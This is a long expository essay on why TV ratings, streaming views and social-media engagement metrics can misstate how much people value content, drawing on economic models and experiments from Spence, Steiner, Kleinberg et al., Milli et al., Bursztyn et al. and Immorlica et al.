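Charging customers partly addresses the problem, since people will pay more for something they value more. But Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, argues that prices still leave out how much quality is worth to customers who would have bought the product anyway.

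Suppose a channel has 100 devoted customers who would pay up to £15 a month and 100 lukewarm ones who would pay up to £10. It has to charge everyone the same price, and it earns the most by charging £10 and selling to all 200, for £2,000 a month. Better research would make the channel worth £5 more a month to each devoted customer and £1 more to each lukewarm one, or £600 in total. But the channel can raise its price by only £1 without losing the lukewarm customers, so it would earn just £200 more. Selling only to the devoted customers at £20 would bring in £2,000, no more than it earns now. If the research costs £400 a month, the channel won't pay for it, even though it would be worth £600 to customers.

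A channel can also provide too much of a quality for the same reason. Suppose instead that a flashier studio is worth £4 more to each lukewarm customer and nothing to the devoted ones. The channel can now charge everyone £14 and earn £800 more, although the studio adds only £400 of value. It will build the studio even if it costs £600.

In both cases the channel responds to the customers who are close to leaving. To judge whether it spends the right amount on quality, a regulator would need to know what quality is worth to the average customer, which Spence points out is hard to discover. A channel funded by advertising is an even more extreme case because its viewers pay nothing. It gains from a better programme only if the improvement makes someone tune in or watch for longer. If a viewer would have watched the whole programme anyway, enjoying it twice as much adds nothing to the rating.

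### What a television rating counts

A rating estimates the percentage of households, or of people in some group, who are watching a programme. Advertisers pay for these audiences, so viewers indirectly influence what gets made. *The media and advertising* (Anderson and Gabszewicz, 2005) describes viewers as voting with their eyeballs, but with some votes counting more than others. Advertisers will pay more for people who are likely to change what they buy, so programming tends to suit those people's tastes.

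For decades, ratings in many American local markets also left out most of the year. Nielsen, which produces them, collected viewing diaries from households across the country in four "sweeps" periods, in November, February, May and July. Stations used the results to set advertising prices for the following months, so they had good reason to save their best material for the sweeps. These periods became known for celebrity guests, big films and alarming investigations on the local news.

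Suppose a station normally has a rating of 10, and it owns twelve films that would each raise one week's rating to 14. If it shows one a month, four of them fall in the sixteen sweeps weeks, and the measured average is 11. If it shows all twelve during sweeps, the measured average is 13. The average over the whole year is about 10.9 either way. An advertiser who buys time in October based on the 13 overpays for an audience of 10, unless he knows about the practice and discounts for it. Advertisers did know, so the harm may have fallen mainly on viewers, who had many attractive programs competing for their time in November and few in October.

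Even a perfect year-round rating counts all viewers equally, however much they care about what they watch. In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner showed how this can affect the choice of programmes. In Anderson and Gabszewicz's version of his argument, 67% of viewers will watch only game shows and 33% will watch only sport. One of two competing channels is already showing a game show. If the second also shows a game show, it gets half of the larger group, or 33.5% of viewers. If it shows sport, it gets 33%. It chooses the game show, so the 33% who want sport have nothing to watch.

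Suppose each game show fan would pay £1 for an evening's viewing and each sports fan, who cares more, would pay £5. If the second game show is exactly as good as the first, it adds no value, while sport would have added £165 for every 100 viewers. The channel still chooses the game show because it gains half a percentage point of audience.

One reason not to take this result too literally is that it depends on the number of channels. A third channel would get about 22% of viewers with another game show, so it would choose sport. Wildman and Owen also point out, in *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry*, that two game shows are rarely identical and some viewers benefit from having a choice.

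Steiner's conclusion about ownership also depends on his assumptions about viewers. He argued that a monopolist with two channels would serve both groups, because it would gain nothing by splitting its own game show audience. In 1977 Jack Beebe replied that if sports fans will settle for a game show when nothing else is on, the monopolist can show one game show to everybody, while competing channels have more reason to differ.

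Anderson and Coate (1999), in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, make a more basic criticism of the older models, which assume that every programme carries a fixed number of advertisements and earns a fixed amount per viewer. Broadcasters choose how many advertisements to show, and viewers dislike advertisements, so both the size of the audience and the price of reaching it depend on that choice. They therefore regard the older conclusions about programming as suspect, though intuitively appealing. The point about intensity doesn't depend on the exact advertising rate. A talk radio station that can't cover its costs from advertising may never exist, even if its few listeners would value it at far more than it costs to run.

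### What subscription changes

If the sports channel can charge a fee, the half-point no longer matters. It could charge each of its 33 viewers up to £5, while a second game show channel would have to compete on price with an identical rival. Revenue then reflects how much viewers care as well as how many there are.

Wildman and Owen review a more general model by Michael Spence and Bruce Owen, in which programmes vary continuously instead of falling into fixed types. In this model, competitive television funded by advertising is biased against programmes that appeal to few people, programmes that some people value intensely, and expensive programmes. Direct payment greatly reduces these biases but doesn't remove them. A channel that charges every viewer the same price can't collect all that its keenest viewers would pay, so some programmes worth more than they cost don't get made.

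Charging viewers also creates problems. Once a programme exists, an extra viewer costs almost nothing to serve, but a £5 fee shuts out someone who would have got £3 of enjoyment from it. Anderson and Coate find that allowing broadcasters to charge can reduce the total benefit to everyone involved. Wildman and Owen describe how people can also lose when some viewers leave a free programme for a paid one they prefer. The free programme then has a smaller audience to sell to advertisers, so its quality may fall or it may disappear. They noted that major boxing matches had already moved to pay television, so fans without a subscription could no longer see them.

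Streaming services charge for a bundle, which brings back part of the original problem. A Netflix subscriber pays the same whether she watches one series she adores or thirty she finds tolerable. Her decision to keep paying reflects how much she values the service, and a single beloved series may be enough to keep her, but the payment doesn't show which series she stayed for. To decide what to make next, the company needs other evidence, and the most obvious is what people watch.

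### What counts as a view

Netflix has changed its public measure of popularity several times. In the figures it occasionally announced in 2018 and 2019, it counted accounts that had watched at least 70% of a film or of one episode of a series. In January 2020 it switched to counting accounts that had watched for at least two minutes, which it said was long enough to show that the choice was deliberate. The new figures were about 35% higher on average. The change alone raised the reported audience for the nature series *Our Planet*, for example, from 33 million accounts to 45 million.

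In November 2021 Netflix began publishing weekly lists ranked by total hours viewed. This ranking favoured long series over films, so in June 2023 Netflix started dividing the hours by the running time and calling the result "views". Under this definition, 100 million hours of viewing count as 10 million views for a ten-hour series and 50 million views for a two-hour film.

The choice of definition can decide which title is the hit. Consider three imaginary titles:

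- a ten-hour series that 10 million accounts watch to the end;
- a two-hour film that 20 million accounts finish and another 10 million abandon after 15 minutes;
- a heavily promoted ten-hour series that 40 million accounts try for six minutes and then abandon.

| Measure (all figures in millions) | Finished series | Film | Abandoned series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that watched 70% of a film or episode | 10 | 20 | 0 |
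| Accounts that watched for two minutes | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Hours viewed | 100 | 42.5 | 4 |
| Views (hours divided by running time) | 10 | 21.3 | 0.4 |

The two-minute rule is the easiest to satisfy without pleasing anyone, since a striking thumbnail and a loud first scene may be enough. Counting hours fixes that but rewards length. Dividing hours by running time removes the reward for length and is probably the best of the four measures for most purposes. But 10 million views of a ten-hour series could mean that 10 million accounts finished it or that 100 million watched one hour and gave up, and a producer deciding whether to make a second series would want to know which.

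None of the four measures includes how much people liked what they watched. These are also only the public figures, and a company that knows exactly when each subscriber pauses, quits or cancels doesn't need them to decide which programmes to commission.

### The case for trusting what people watch

Still, what people choose to watch on Netflix seems to reflect their tastes to a considerable extent. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of Netflix's recommendations from people's existing preferences. This is difficult because Netflix recommends what it expects each person to like, so someone who watches a recommended thriller may have wanted a thriller anyway.

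In their model, a user chooses once a day to watch one of about 7,000 titles or nothing. The chance of choosing a title depends on how well it fits the user's viewing history, plus a bonus if the home page recommends it. The size of the bonus depends on where the title appears. They estimated the model from about two million American users over 35 days in early 2025. To separate the bonus from existing taste, they used differences in what the system showed to otherwise similar users, some of which come from deliberate random exploration.

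They also ran an experiment that made certain kinds of title more or less prominent for eight groups of about a million users each. The model's predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

Zielnicki and colleagues then simulated what people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender system. Engagement would fall by 16% with random recommendations, by 12% if everyone saw the same most popular titles, and by 4% with a basic version of the kind of personalised system Netflix used about ten years earlier. The popularity list would also concentrate viewing much more heavily on a few titles, raising a standard index of concentration by 42.5%.

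Why people watch what Netflix recommends matters more for the question of value. Zielnicki and colleagues compared how likely users are to choose a title recommended to them with how likely average users are to choose it without the recommendation. About 51% of the difference arises because the system picks people who were already more likely to watch the title. Another 42% arises because those people respond more strongly to the recommendation than others would. Only about 7% comes from the general effect of showing any title to any user. Moderately popular titles gain the most from good targeting, presumably because they have a sizeable audience that might not otherwise find them.

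Netflix's recommendations work mainly by matching people with programmes that suit their existing habits, so viewing figures don't mostly reflect what Netflix puts at the top of the screen. Viewers also pay for the service and could spend their evening doing something else. An economist who treats choices as evidence of value can therefore reasonably take the extra engagement as a sign that the system helps people find programmes they want. Zielnicki and colleagues add that earlier research has linked engagement and variety to satisfaction and to whether subscribers stay.

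The researchers decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit, though, and the way they measure engagement explains why. "Engagement" is the probability that a user watches anything on a given day. A title counts once somebody has watched it for a set number of minutes, and if she watches several that day, the researchers pick one at random. The measure therefore treats an evening with a favourite film the same as a short stretch of a sitcom that was on while she cooked. If a system helped people find better programmes without changing how often they watched, measured engagement would not rise.

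The model also infers taste from past viewing, so it treats a habit that somebody regrets as a strong preference, and a recommender system that encourages the habit scores well. All six researchers had worked for Netflix, five as employees with a financial stake in the company and one as a paid contractor. They disclose this, and the experiment gives some protection against modelling shaped by what they hoped to find, but it tested predictions of what people watch and did not measure whether they were glad to have watched it.

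## When people choose what they later regret

Someone who means to watch one episode and watches four adds three extra episodes to the viewing figures, even if she regrets it the next day. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. He may conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, when she was hoping he would take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right. Even a host who means well cannot tell from an empty bowl alone whether his guest wants more.

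Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model of a platform whose only goal is to please its users. The platform can observe how long people stay, but not how much they value the time. Any harm in the model therefore comes from treating behaviour as preference, and would occur even if the platform sold no advertising.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In the model, a user scrolls through a stream of items, such as posts or short videos, and two selves share control. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self, which thinks ahead, decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, so "utility" here means utility to the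 reflective self.

Four numbers describe the user's situation:

- **Value (*v*)** is what an average item is worth to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- **Span (*q*)** is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- **Moreishness (*p*)** is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user carries on automatically.
- **The outside option (*W*)** is what the user could have got from doing something else in the time one item takes.

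A session has two phases. In the first, the user still wants to be there. She loses interest with probability 1 − *q* after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, just as it takes six rolls of a die, on average, to get a six. Each of these items gives her a net gain of *v* − *W*.

In the second phase she has had enough but may not manage to leave. The last item she wanted hooks her with probability *p*, and so does every item after that. The chance that she sees at least one unwanted item is *p*, the chance that she sees at least two is *p*², and so on, which adds up to an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted items. She gets nothing from them, and each costs her *W*. Putting the two phases together gives

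expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected utility is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and the session length is zero.

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 2 and *q* is 0.8. The user then wants five items on average and gains one unit from each. The first four rows of the table show what happens as the content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes. In the last row, the content is not moreish but holds her genuine interest for longer.

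| Moreishness (*p*) | Span (*q*) | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

Increasing moreishness can double the average session from five items to ten while wiping out everything the user gained from the app. If moreishness rises any further, she quits. The platform's staff would see engagement climb steadily and then suddenly drop to zero, much as when a very heavy user abruptly deletes her account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness can vary, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero.

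A longer span also doubles the session to ten items, but it doubles her utility. So a team that knows only that sessions have doubled can't tell whether its users have each gained five units of utility or lost five. More experiments won't help if they measure only session length, because the team will just get a more precise estimate of the same ambiguous number.

### When moreish content is worth having

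Moreishness alone is not a reason for platforms to remove something. A comedian's clips may be hard to stop watching because they are funny, and people value them for the same reason. Kleinberg and colleagues model this by letting value rise with moreishness. Suppose an item in the example above is worth 2 + *p*. As *p* increases from zero, utility rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5, at a *p* of about 0.55 and an average session of 6.2 items. Beyond that point, utility falls while sessions keep lengthening, so a platform that raised engagement as far as possible, to about 14.5 items per session, would leave its users with zero utility.

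Engagement can also mislead when people have perfect self-control. Someone who wants to fix a dripping tap may watch a ten-part series because nobody has made a good short video. If no item is moreish, but *v* falls to 1.3 while *q* rises to 0.9, the average session doubles from five items to ten and utility falls from 5 to 3. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most engaging content can be worse than the best content only if it is either more moreish or both longer in span and lower in value. If no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, pursuing engagement gives users nearly the best possible result.

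The design of a page also affects moreishness. Autoplay gives the reflective self fewer chances to step in. A page of suggested videos interrupts the user, but each thumbnail can also tempt her to keep watching. If each has a 5% chance of hooking the impulsive self, a page of ten will do so about 40% of the time. More thumbnails also give the reflective self a better choice, so the best number isn't obvious. A platform that chooses the number by testing for engagement will tend to show too many, although Kleinberg and colleagues construct an exception.

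If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app on a given day, a platform's content has probably become more moreish. The platform can also suggest breaks and track how many users leave afterward. A break gives users who were merely hooked a chance to leave, while those who still want to be there will carry on, so a large number of departures suggests moreish content. This assumes that the break interrupts people, which a reminder may not do. The sleep reminders in Luo's experiment increased late-night use.

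### What Twitter users wanted to see

The model shows that engagement and utility can diverge, but not how often they do. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for this gap on Twitter, before it became X. Twitter's ranking software predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying, retweeting or spending at least two minutes on it.

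A user's feed may be angry because they chose to follow angry people, rather than because the software favours anger. Milli and colleagues therefore compared the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each user with the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the tweets, then answered questions about each tweet, with the tweets shown in random order. Some people took part more than once over two weeks in February 2023, for a total of 1,730 surveys. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis methods in advance.

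The table gives the main differences, in standard deviations of the scores for the chronological feeds. An "out-group" is the other side in politics.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the author's out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the reader's own out-group | −0.17 |
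| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see tweets like these | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see political tweets like these | −0.18 |

If the scores were normally distributed, the average engagement feed would score higher than about 68% of chronological feeds on anger, but higher than only about 52% on how much users wanted its tweets. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the engagement ranking increased the time people spent on the site. But when Milli and colleagues asked users about the tweets, they found that users wanted the engagement-ranked ones hardly more than the chronological ones overall, and wanted the political ones less.

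The small overall gain presumably came from tweets about other subjects, so the ranking may have worked reasonably well for jokes, sport and news from friends. This fits the contrast Germano and colleagues draw between political news and entertainment.

Milli and colleagues expected the engagement feed to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that platforms keep the rankings that bring people back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. Such a mix of feelings is hard to capture in a single satisfaction score, and even harder to capture in minutes of use.

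The size of these effects is uncertain. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. Answering questions about some twenty tweets in a row is tiring and unlike normal scrolling, although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. The researchers also relied on participants to judge the emotions and hostility in the tweets, but labels from the language model GPT-4 led to similar results. Writers may have already learned to post what the ranking rewarded, which would make the chronological feed angrier too and cause the comparison to understate the ranking's full effect.

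The audit shows only that predicted engagement was a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted. It doesn't show that impulse caused the mismatch. Someone who would rather not have seen a tweet may still spend half an hour arguing with it because she thinks the argument matters.

### Ranking by what people say they want

A natural remedy is to show people more of what they ask for. Milli and colleagues simulated this by giving each tweet a score of 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not. They selected the ten highest-scoring tweets from the roughly twenty that each user had rated, breaking ties at random. The new feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and more happiness.

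However, the new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. It also didn't significantly change how readers felt about either side.

The small pool of tweets may partly explain this. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side, but about half the pool came from a ranking that favoured hostile ones. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards an out-group. This greatly reduced hostility and avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side. Ties are common when there are only three possible scores, so the rule for breaking them strongly affects the ranking.

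Earlier research on Facebook, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found the opposite pattern for groups defined by race or religion. Engagement ranking showed people more of their own group than ranking by stated preference did. One explanation is that people favour their own race or religion partly without thinking and disapprove when they think about it, whereas they favour their own political side deliberately. If so, asking people what they want will correct some biases and reinforce others.

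### Hiding toxic posts

Milli and colleagues compared feeds at a single moment. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues changed what people saw for six weeks and measured what they did. The researchers recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, who installed a browser extension on their computers. The extension recorded activity for two weeks, then began hiding toxic text from a randomly chosen group without notice. The researchers defined toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to drive people out of a discussion, and used software to predict how many readers would see a comment that way.

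The extension hid about 7% of the posts, comments and replies in the treatment group, which cut the average toxicity of what these users saw by 73%. Their time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or about 9%. They saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. An index of engagement across all three platforms, including time, reactions and clicks, fell by 0.054 standard deviations, which is a small effect. But the loss of advertising views on Facebook would matter to a company that sells them.

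Two findings make it more likely that the toxicity itself kept people engaged, and that engagement didn't fall simply because posts were removed from a feed designed for it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point to another experiment, in which Facebook users saw less from people who shared their views but spent as much time on the site as before. They also found that the mix of topics hardly changed when the extension hid toxic posts.

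The researchers then tested this directly in a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, an 18% increase relative to the average. Clicking took time and earned them nothing extra, so curiosity is a plausible explanation.

To find out whether people were worse off, the researchers asked them how much money they would want for reading similar posts in future. There was some evidence that people wanted more for reading a hateful post than for a comparable neutral one, which suggests they disliked it. A post that was profane but not hateful made no significant difference to the amount. People found the hateful post less entertaining than a similar harmless one, but the profane post more entertaining. A moderator who removed everything with a high toxicity score would therefore remove some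 things that people enjoy.

The drop in Facebook use could mean that users had less to enjoy or that they had fewer quarrels to get drawn into. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe someone who hates toxic posts but can't resist reading the replies when she sees one, and perhaps adding her own. More toxic posts would then make her use the site more and like it less. One of the researchers, summarizing the study for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, warns against using changes in engagement to measure changes in welfare.

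Members of the treatment group spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites that the extension left alone, mainly social media such as Reddit. This could mean that they missed the quarrels and looked for them elsewhere, or only that they were filling the time they had saved. Their own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, which would benefit other users even if they themselves gained nothing. Northwestern University (2026) reports a test of another approach, a feed that gave less weight to extreme users, which reduced exposure to toxic posts while preserving people's enjoyment.

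### Using an app and wishing it did not exist

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, nobody who uses a platform is worse off on average than if it didn't exist, because the reflective self can always refuse to open it. This assumes that users predict their own behaviour correctly and that their alternatives don't get worse when other people use the platform. The second assumption is doubtful for social media. If all of a student's friends arrange their evenings on Instagram, an evening without it is lonelier than it would be if Instagram didn't exist.

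Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, study what they call product market traps, in which people choose to use a product but would be better off if nobody used it. Suppose a student's well-being is 0 if nobody on campus uses an app. If everyone else joins and she doesn't, it is −60, because she misses invitations and jokes. If she joins too, it is −10, so she joins. If each unit is worth a dollar, someone would have to pay her at least $50 to leave on her own, but she would pay up to $10 to have everyone leave, including herself.

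A person who joins may be completely rational, with no weakness of will and no reason to regret her decision. Joining is her best available option, but everyone else's choices have made all her options worse.

An economist measuring the app's value in the usual way would ask what she needs to be paid to give it up, and would record a benefit of $50. The true figure is a loss of $10. In general,

value of having access = value of the product existing − well-being of someone left out

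In the example, this is −10 − (−60) = 50. When being left out is unpleasant, the first quantity is larger than the second, and can be positive even when the second is negative.

This weakens the case for treating the £10 someone pays for an album as evidence of its value to her. If part of the benefit is being able to join in when her friends talk about the album, she is comparing owning it with being the only one who hasn't heard it. She might have been just as happy if it had never come out. This effect is probably small for most records, but it could account for most of what people pay for in a service whose main attraction is that everybody else uses it.

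### What students would pay

Bursztyn and colleagues measured both quantities in 2023 among American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. Students chose between keeping the account and giving it up for various sums, until the researchers had narrowed the answer to a $20 range. The students knew that a computer would draw a random offer, and that anyone selected would receive it only if it was at least the amount they had asked for. A student who asked for too much could miss a deal worth having, so it made sense to answer honestly.

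They then asked how much money students would want for deactivating if all the other participants at their university had also been asked to deactivate for money. Finally, they asked students to choose whether all participants would deactivate or all would keep their accounts. A student who preferred a campus without TikTok to one with TikTok plus $40 for herself was in effect willing to pay $40 to be rid of it.

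| Average for users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share willing to pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Non-users were willing to pay even more to have others leave the platforms, an average of $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, although the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people.

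The TikTok result is the stronger of the two. Most Instagram users were not willing to pay for everyone to leave, and the median user valued Instagram's existence at $10. The average is negative because some of those who wanted it gone gave it a large negative value. Many Instagram users therefore seem to be trapped, while others on the same campus would be worse off without the platform.

The second row of the table suggests that the trap would be hard to escape by agreement. Even when others had been asked to leave, the average user still wanted nearly $40 to leave too. As in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each student would like everyone to leave but would be tempted to stay herself. Some may have liked the idea of being among the few on campus who still knew what was happening online.

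In *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief based on the same experiment, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report why people keep using platforms they would prefer did not exist. The most common reason was fear of missing out, given by 40% of these TikTok users and 76% of these Instagram users.

The brief also points out that a company can increase use of its product by making things worse for people who don't use it. TikTok hides comments on videos, and X blocks full threads, for people without accounts. To the extent that such features draw in people who would have been content without an account, they game the metric, and counting new accounts doesn't separate them from real improvements.

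### How solid the payments are

Bursztyn and colleagues had promised to carry out a mass deactivation at any university where they recruited more than two-thirds of the students, but they never reached that threshold, so none took place. They acknowledge that their instructions may have been close to deceptive. But participants in the Instagram part of the study put the chance of a deactivation at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely were no less negative about the platform, so most students probably took the question seriously.

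Selection is a bigger problem. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who refuse to consider giving up an app probably value it more. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The sample was also all students, mostly women. Older people who use Facebook to keep up with relatives could easily give different answers.

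The two ways of asking also give different results. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay for everyone at their university to leave the platform for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. The questions differ in scope, but TikTok looks worse than Instagram on the first and better on the second. The experiment is good evidence that many students feel trapped, but much weaker evidence of how many.

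Some members of the team disclose in the brief that they founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to spend time away from social media together. The company gives them an interest in the finding, though it doesn't affect the choices students made.

### Surveys have biases too

The wish to look good can distort what people say about their bedtimes, and it may also distort what they say about political tweets. This could create a gap between their behaviour and their survey answers even if they fully enjoyed the tweets. It might also explain why the gap appeared for politics, where people care about how they see themselves, and not for tweets in general.

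Payments are harder to dismiss than opinions, because a student who exaggerates her dislike of TikTok risks giving up real money. To check whether students were just expressing hostility to technology companies, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps and Apple Maps. Users put a large positive value on the existence of these apps, and only 5% of people said they would prefer a world without them. Large technology companies make these apps too, so a general dislike of such companies is unlikely to explain the students' answers about social media. The comparison is weaker evidence against the possibility that students have absorbed a common view that social media in particular is bad for people, because navigation apps rarely attract that criticism.

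Even sincere regret may be a poor guide to what people value, because the next morning they still feel the tiredness but no longer feel the enjoyment. Some people also disapprove of their own leisure. A man who believes he ought to read serious novels may regret every evening he spent on soap operas, even though he needed the rest and would have been too tired to read much. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people's real preferences are the ones they hold on reflection. This is a reasonable assumption for a model, but the model is not evidence that it is true.

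In the model, minimising regret can leave the user worse off. In the example where moreish items are also more valuable, her utility peaks at 6.5 when *p* is about 0.55, even though she sees an average of 1.2 unwanted items per session. If the platform removed everything moreish, she would see no unwanted items, but her utility would fall to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues note that eliminating regret can't be the platform's goal, because someone who never opens the app has no regrets about it.

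These objections count against treating any single survey answer as the truth about what people value. They have less force when people act on their later judgement, for example by adding break reminders to their own feeds. Adding a reminder is a choice, so anyone who believes that choices reveal preferences has to take it as seriously as scrolling. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms track such limits, because if more users set them as engagement rises, the extra engagement is probably making users worse off. This signal will miss people who don't realise how much time they spend, and people who stay because their friends do, since a break reminder wouldn't solve their problem.

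## How writers and video makers adapt to clicks

Milli and colleagues compared two rankings of tweets that people had already written. A test like this can miss what may be a ranking's largest effect, which is on what people make next. If nobody at a newspaper has ever looked at its click figures, the most-clicked articles may be among its best, because the writers were only trying to write good articles. This link between clicks and quality depends on nobody writing for clicks. If the editor starts giving the top of the home page to whatever gets the most clicks, the writers will learn that a teasing headline attracts clicks in less time than another week of reporting. Video makers learn the same about thumbnails, and songwriters who are paid per play learn it about introductions.

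Competition for clicks can also make people work harder. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, makers could only inflate a score. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) studies a game in which makers can also improve their work.

### A contest between quality and tricks

Each maker in the game produces one item and decides how much quality and how many tricks to put into it. Quality, such as careful fact-checking, costs more than tricks, such as a sensational title. Both increase engagement, but quality makes the item better for the user and tricks make it worse. The platform shows each user the item with the highest engagement score, excluding any that would be worse for her than doing something else, which has zero utility. A maker earns money only if the platform shows the item, but pays to make it either way.

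In this example with invented numbers, two video makers, Ann and Ben, compete for one viewer in a single round, and being shown is worth £10. A unit of quality costs £1 and a unit of tricks costs 10p. A video's engagement score is its quality plus its tricks, while the viewer's utility is 2 plus quality minus tricks.

Ann spends £4 on a video with four units of quality and no tricks. It would give the viewer a utility of 6 and has an engagement score of 4. Ben spends £3.50 on three units of quality and five of tricks. His video gives the viewer a utility of zero, but its engagement score is 8, so the platform shows it and Ann loses her £4. Ben couldn't have won with tricks alone. Nine units of tricks and no quality would have scored 9, but the viewer's utility would have been −7 and she would have left. Ann could have beaten him by adding six units of tricks to her video for another 60p.

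The makers choose at the same time, so neither can see the other's choice and outdo it. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, each picks at random from a range of combinations. The table uses the same invented numbers to show the average result for the video the viewer watches.

| How the platform ranks | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Viewer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
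| By engagement, tricks cost 10p | 5.9 | 7.9 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| By engagement, tricks cost 50p | 3.8 | 5.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| By quality | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Ranking by quality is an ideal, since platforms usually can't observe quality directly.

When the platform ranks by engagement, quality and tricks rise together. A viewer will tolerate two units of tricks in a video with no quality, but the maker has to match each further unit with a unit of quality or she will leave. The best-made videos therefore also have the most tricks. This might explain why a carefully researched article can have a silly headline. If viewers differ in their tolerance for tricks, Immorlica and colleagues can prove the pattern only among items aimed at the same kind of viewer.

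More surprisingly, making tricks more expensive can lower the average quality of what people watch. In the table, average quality falls from 5.9 to 3.8 when the price of a trick rises from 10p to 50p. The makers still need tricks to win and their total spending doesn't change, so they have less left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a platform could therefore raise quality by publishing its ranking formula, because makers would waste less effort working out what it rewards.

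In the example, though, the viewer gains nothing from the higher quality, because the makers add enough tricks to cancel it out. "Quality" in this model means effort that helps the viewer, so a high-quality video can still be unpleasant to watch. The result therefore gives little reason to make tricks easier if the aim is to help viewers.

Viewers can even be worse off under engagement ranking than under random recommendation. If the platform chooses at random, each maker has an even chance of being shown no matter what they do, so neither spends anything. The viewer gets a plain video worth 2, which is better than an elaborate one worth nothing. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random recommendation is always better for viewers when all users have the same tolerance and a plain item is worth something to them. When tolerance varies, either method can be better.

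Engagement ranking can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality, but only if users differ. Suppose tricks are free to add and a plain video is worth 10 units of utility to everybody. Half of viewers refuse to watch anything with tricks in it, and the rest lose two units for each trick. In equilibrium, each of two makers uses tricks half the time. A quarter of the time both use them, so the viewers who refuse tricks have nothing to watch. Makers also invest less in quality, because a video with tricks can win only half the audience, and one without them often loses the tolerant half to a rival that uses them. Engagement averages about 4.1. If the platform ranked by quality, both makers would compete for the whole audience and engagement would average 6.7.

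This last result means that even a company that wants only engagement could lose by ranking for it. But the proof uses a special case with many kinds of users who are not very tolerant, so it shows that this can happen but gives little indication of how often it does.

### Judging a video before watching it

Immorlica and colleagues used tweets from the survey by Milli and colleagues to check whether quality and tricks go together. They treated how angry a tweet seemed to readers as a measure of tricks, and its number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in the chronological ones. It was practically zero for non-political tweets in the chronological feeds.

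This weakly supports the model. Likes are a form of engagement, and people may like a tweet because it is angry. The same correlation could therefore appear even if the angry tweets were no better made than the others.

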